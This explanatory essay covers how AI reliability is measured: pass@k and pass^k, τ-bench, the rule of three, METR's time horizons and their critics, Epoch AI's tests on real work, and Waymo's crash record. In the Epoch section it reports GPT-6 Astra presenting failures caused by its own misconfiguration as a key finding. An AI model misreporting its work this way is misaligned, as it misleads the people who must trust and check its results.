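A machine that succeeds 60% of the time has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts (pass@8) and a 1.7% chance of succeeding in all 8 (pass^8). Pass@k suits a mathematician who can check every proof and throw away the bad ones, but a shop whose chatbot issues refunds needs pass^k. To have a 90% chance of issuing 8 correct refunds in a row, the chatbot must be right 98.7% of the time.

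A test has many tasks, and an average of 60% can come about in different ways:

| Success on a set of tasks | One attempt | At least one of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 60% of the time | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 60% of tasks always succeed, the rest never | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In 2024, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, a test of language models as customer-service agents, and pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts. A second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to exchange an order. The agent can look up and change the shop's records but has to follow the shop's written rules, and software compares the final records with the correct ones. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on average, and its pass^8 was below 25%, a poor result for a shop. But if every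 task had been equally hard for the model, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have handled some kinds of request nearly every time. A shop could have used it for those, provided it could tell in advance which they were.

Agents have become more consistent since then, at least on some tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. At a 90% win rate, the chance of winning 8 runs in a row is still only 43%.

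A high pass@k can also be less impressive than it sounds. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that solved none of the problems in the 2026 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, even with 128 attempts at each. After training on examples chosen to match its weaknesses, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems (26.67%) at least once. But the answers in this contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses at each problem would solve about 12% of them on average, or between three and four. Guessing would seldom solve eight, so the model had probably improved, but by less than the rise from zero suggests.

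### What a run without failures proves

Suppose that a machine has never failed in n trials. Its true failure rate p could still be above zero, since it might have been lucky. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That bound is about 10% after 30 trials and about 1% after 300.

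The rule also works for a machine that has never succeeded. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use it to define what a language model cannot do. If the model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, its success rate is probably below 3/128, or 2.3%, and they treat the problem as one the model cannot solve. They count a problem as feasible when the model solves it at least one time in eight.

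By their own arithmetic, a model that "cannot" solve a problem in 128 attempts may still be able to do every step some of the time. If it gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, of the time, and has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 70%, it solves the problem 17% of the time. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single steps in several algebraic systems, and found that the models' success on longer problems rose and fell with the product of their success rates on the steps. An ability can therefore seem new when a machine has only become more reliable at things it could already do.

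The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases in which people will use the machine. MAKER, the system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, made 1,048,575 moves without an error, which would put its error rate below about 3 in a million. But all those moves belong to one puzzle, so they are weak evidence of its error rate in another. The rule also assumes that the machine stays the same, so 300 error-free trials may no longer count after a developer updates the software.

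### METR's time horizon

Pass^k and the rule of three apply to tasks that a machine tries many times. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares machines on tasks of very different difficulty by how long each task takes people. Its graph of the results has become one of the most widely shared in AI, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople posting it repeatedly.

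For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which software could score. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

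The researchers paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they could. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so two successful attempts of one and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human times.

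Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes people, β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half.

Kwa and colleagues took the 50% mark from item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, which defines a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of answering correctly. The mark is also more practical than a 99% one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort it. If two tasks in a hundred are faulty, even a perfect model can score below 99%.

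Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time, so METR also publishes 80% horizons, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers fix the curve, with β at about 0.81. Extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, but this estimate is unreliable because Kwa and colleagues saw success jump between tasks shorter and longer than a minute, which a smooth curve can't fit. The calculation still explains how a model that looks impressive in headlines can be exasperating to use at work.

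A 50% horizon is an average across tasks. As with τ-bench, a model can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others of similar length. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed ones, its pass^8 on the whole group is about 33%. It would be only 0.4% if the model had a 50% chance of success on every task.

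Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes. In November 2026 METR updated its estimates with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

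### Criticisms of the horizon

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, to which METR gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR says this number measures how difficult a task is, though many people take it to mean that the model can work unattended for nearly five hours. METR adds that models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

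The time assigned to a task also depends on who is timed. METR's contractors did not know the projects they worked on. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One problem, writing simple comments in ten files, took the maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. Models failed all 30 attempts at it, so by the rule of three their success rate was probably below 10%. METR accepts this limit of its task times and advises people to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

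The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were more sensitive to errors in the human times. An error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and counting these attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis supports Kwa and colleagues, who said they trusted the trend more than any one model's horizon because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had put stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also change the trend.

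Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether human time measures difficulty for machines at all. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are the same tenfold step on METR's graph. This is a problem of construct validity, and it means that "doubled every seven months" describes less uniform progress than the phrase suggests.

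METR had too few tasks at the top of the range, a criticism that the longer tasks in the November update partly answer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing specialists on two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

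The most important objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the solver works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but were improving at a similar rate on them as on the tidier ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR says the trends there were similar but the horizons very different. The November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

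Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use among their own staff. At 80% success, the horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the companies measured tasks by how long their experienced employees would take, the difference in how long maintainers and contractors take could account for much of the gap. Converting benchmark scores into horizons adds further error. Employers care about the shorter figure, though, because the machine would be doing the work of experienced employees.

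### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, the group behind FrontierMath, gave models its own staff's work to test how well benchmark scores predict success at a real job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results from November. Graders marked the output of six recent models by hand against the standard that Epoch expects of employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

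*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October edition of the test, which used 11 tasks. A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. Some points are harder to meet than others, and the unmet ones can ruin the rest of the work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 made one too cluttered to read easily. Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it.

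The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement, which agrees with METR's results. In November they tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempts, and choose their own output over better work by people. A model that overrates its own work can't be trusted to choose the best of its k attempts, so a high pass@k would be of little use here.

Epoch's finding that "no model met the standard on any task" partly reflects how it chose the tasks. In October, Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once machines pass them will always make machines look unable to do the job. The finding also depends on whose standard applies. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor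 would, which was below Epoch's standard for its own employees. The individual failures make the study convincing evidence that these models can't replace Epoch's researchers, but it would be poor evidence that they can't do useful research work with someone checking it.

### Waymo's record on the road

Years of ordinary use give more trials than any test. Driving has the best record of such use, because cars cover enormous distances and people already count the crashes.

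In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet that drives n miles without a death probably has a death rate below 3/n per mile. Setting this equal to the human rate gives

n = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

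Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet of 100 self-driving cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years without a death just to show that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. One death would raise the requirement from about 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has now driven about that far. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At RAND's rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had roughly 200 over the same distance, so chance can't explain a difference that large.

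The same distance is much weaker evidence about deaths, which are about 70 times rarer. RAND's calculation requires a record with no deaths, but in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. That death counts even though nobody would blame the Waymo, because the human rate also includes deaths for which the surviving driver was not to blame.

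The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo did the analysis itself and had to decide which human drivers were comparable. It couldn't use national averages because its cars operate in particular cities and have driven mostly on city streets. Police records miss many minor human crashes, which makes people look safer than they are. But the average for human drivers includes drunk and tired ones, and an alert person in a new car would be harder to beat. The miles also come from many versions of the software, so they are not repeated trials of one machine. These problems could change the 82% considerably, but only a very large error would turn it into a human advantage.

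On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Fortune reports that several had driven into a construction closure, and that one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no crashes or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026).

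The ban and the 82% are compatible, because an average over 270 million miles mostly measures ordinary driving, and closed freeways are too rare to affect it much. In Kikkert's terms, the cars had shown excellent control in familiar conditions, but their ability was not yet available across all the conditions a human driver is expected to handle. It also matters that several cars made the same mistake, since cars with the same software tend to fail in the same situations, whereas human drivers' habits vary.

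### How often is often enough?

The required success rate must depend on X and the consequences of failure. For a discovery that others can check, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one success is enough, so the right measure is pass@k, with k as large as resources allow.

One success can also be enough when the task is dangerous. A model that gives working instructions for a weapon once in 100,000 requests is very unreliable at the task, but it would still produce about ten sets of instructions in a million requests. A developer who wants to claim that its model cannot do this needs a very low success rate, which takes many trials to establish. By the rule of three, 300 refusals in a row are compatible with a rate of nearly 1%. The tests must also include people trying hard to make the model comply, since they are the ones who will make these requests.

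For a trade, the natural benchmark is how often competent people succeed, which is often less than one would guess. In METR's original study, the skilled professionals succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or 51%. Someone who says that a model can't do these tasks because it fails half the time would have to say the same of the people. But the comparison also has to include the consequences of failure. A programmer who gives up after two hours usually says so, whereas GPT-6 Astra reported its own mistake as a discovery, which somebody would have had to catch. If checking takes as long as doing the work, even a 90% success rate may save no time.

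When failures can kill, people usually demand that a machine fail less often than a human does. Kalra and David Groves argued against this in a later RAND report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They estimated that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to many deaths, because people would go on driving badly in the meantime. This is a strong argument for allowing driverless cars on the road once they are clearly safer than human drivers. It is weaker when the evidence of their safety comes from ordinary days, because one fault in shared software can cause many accidents at once, and an average from before the fault appeared will not reveal it. A stricter standard leaves a margin for such faults.

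Aviation regulators have long expected catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by trial alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 300 years for a thousand aircraft flying nonstop. Engineers therefore rely on knowing how each part can fail and on fitting backup parts that fail independently. Nobody can yet make that kind of argument for a large neural network, because researchers have traced so few of its internal mechanisms.
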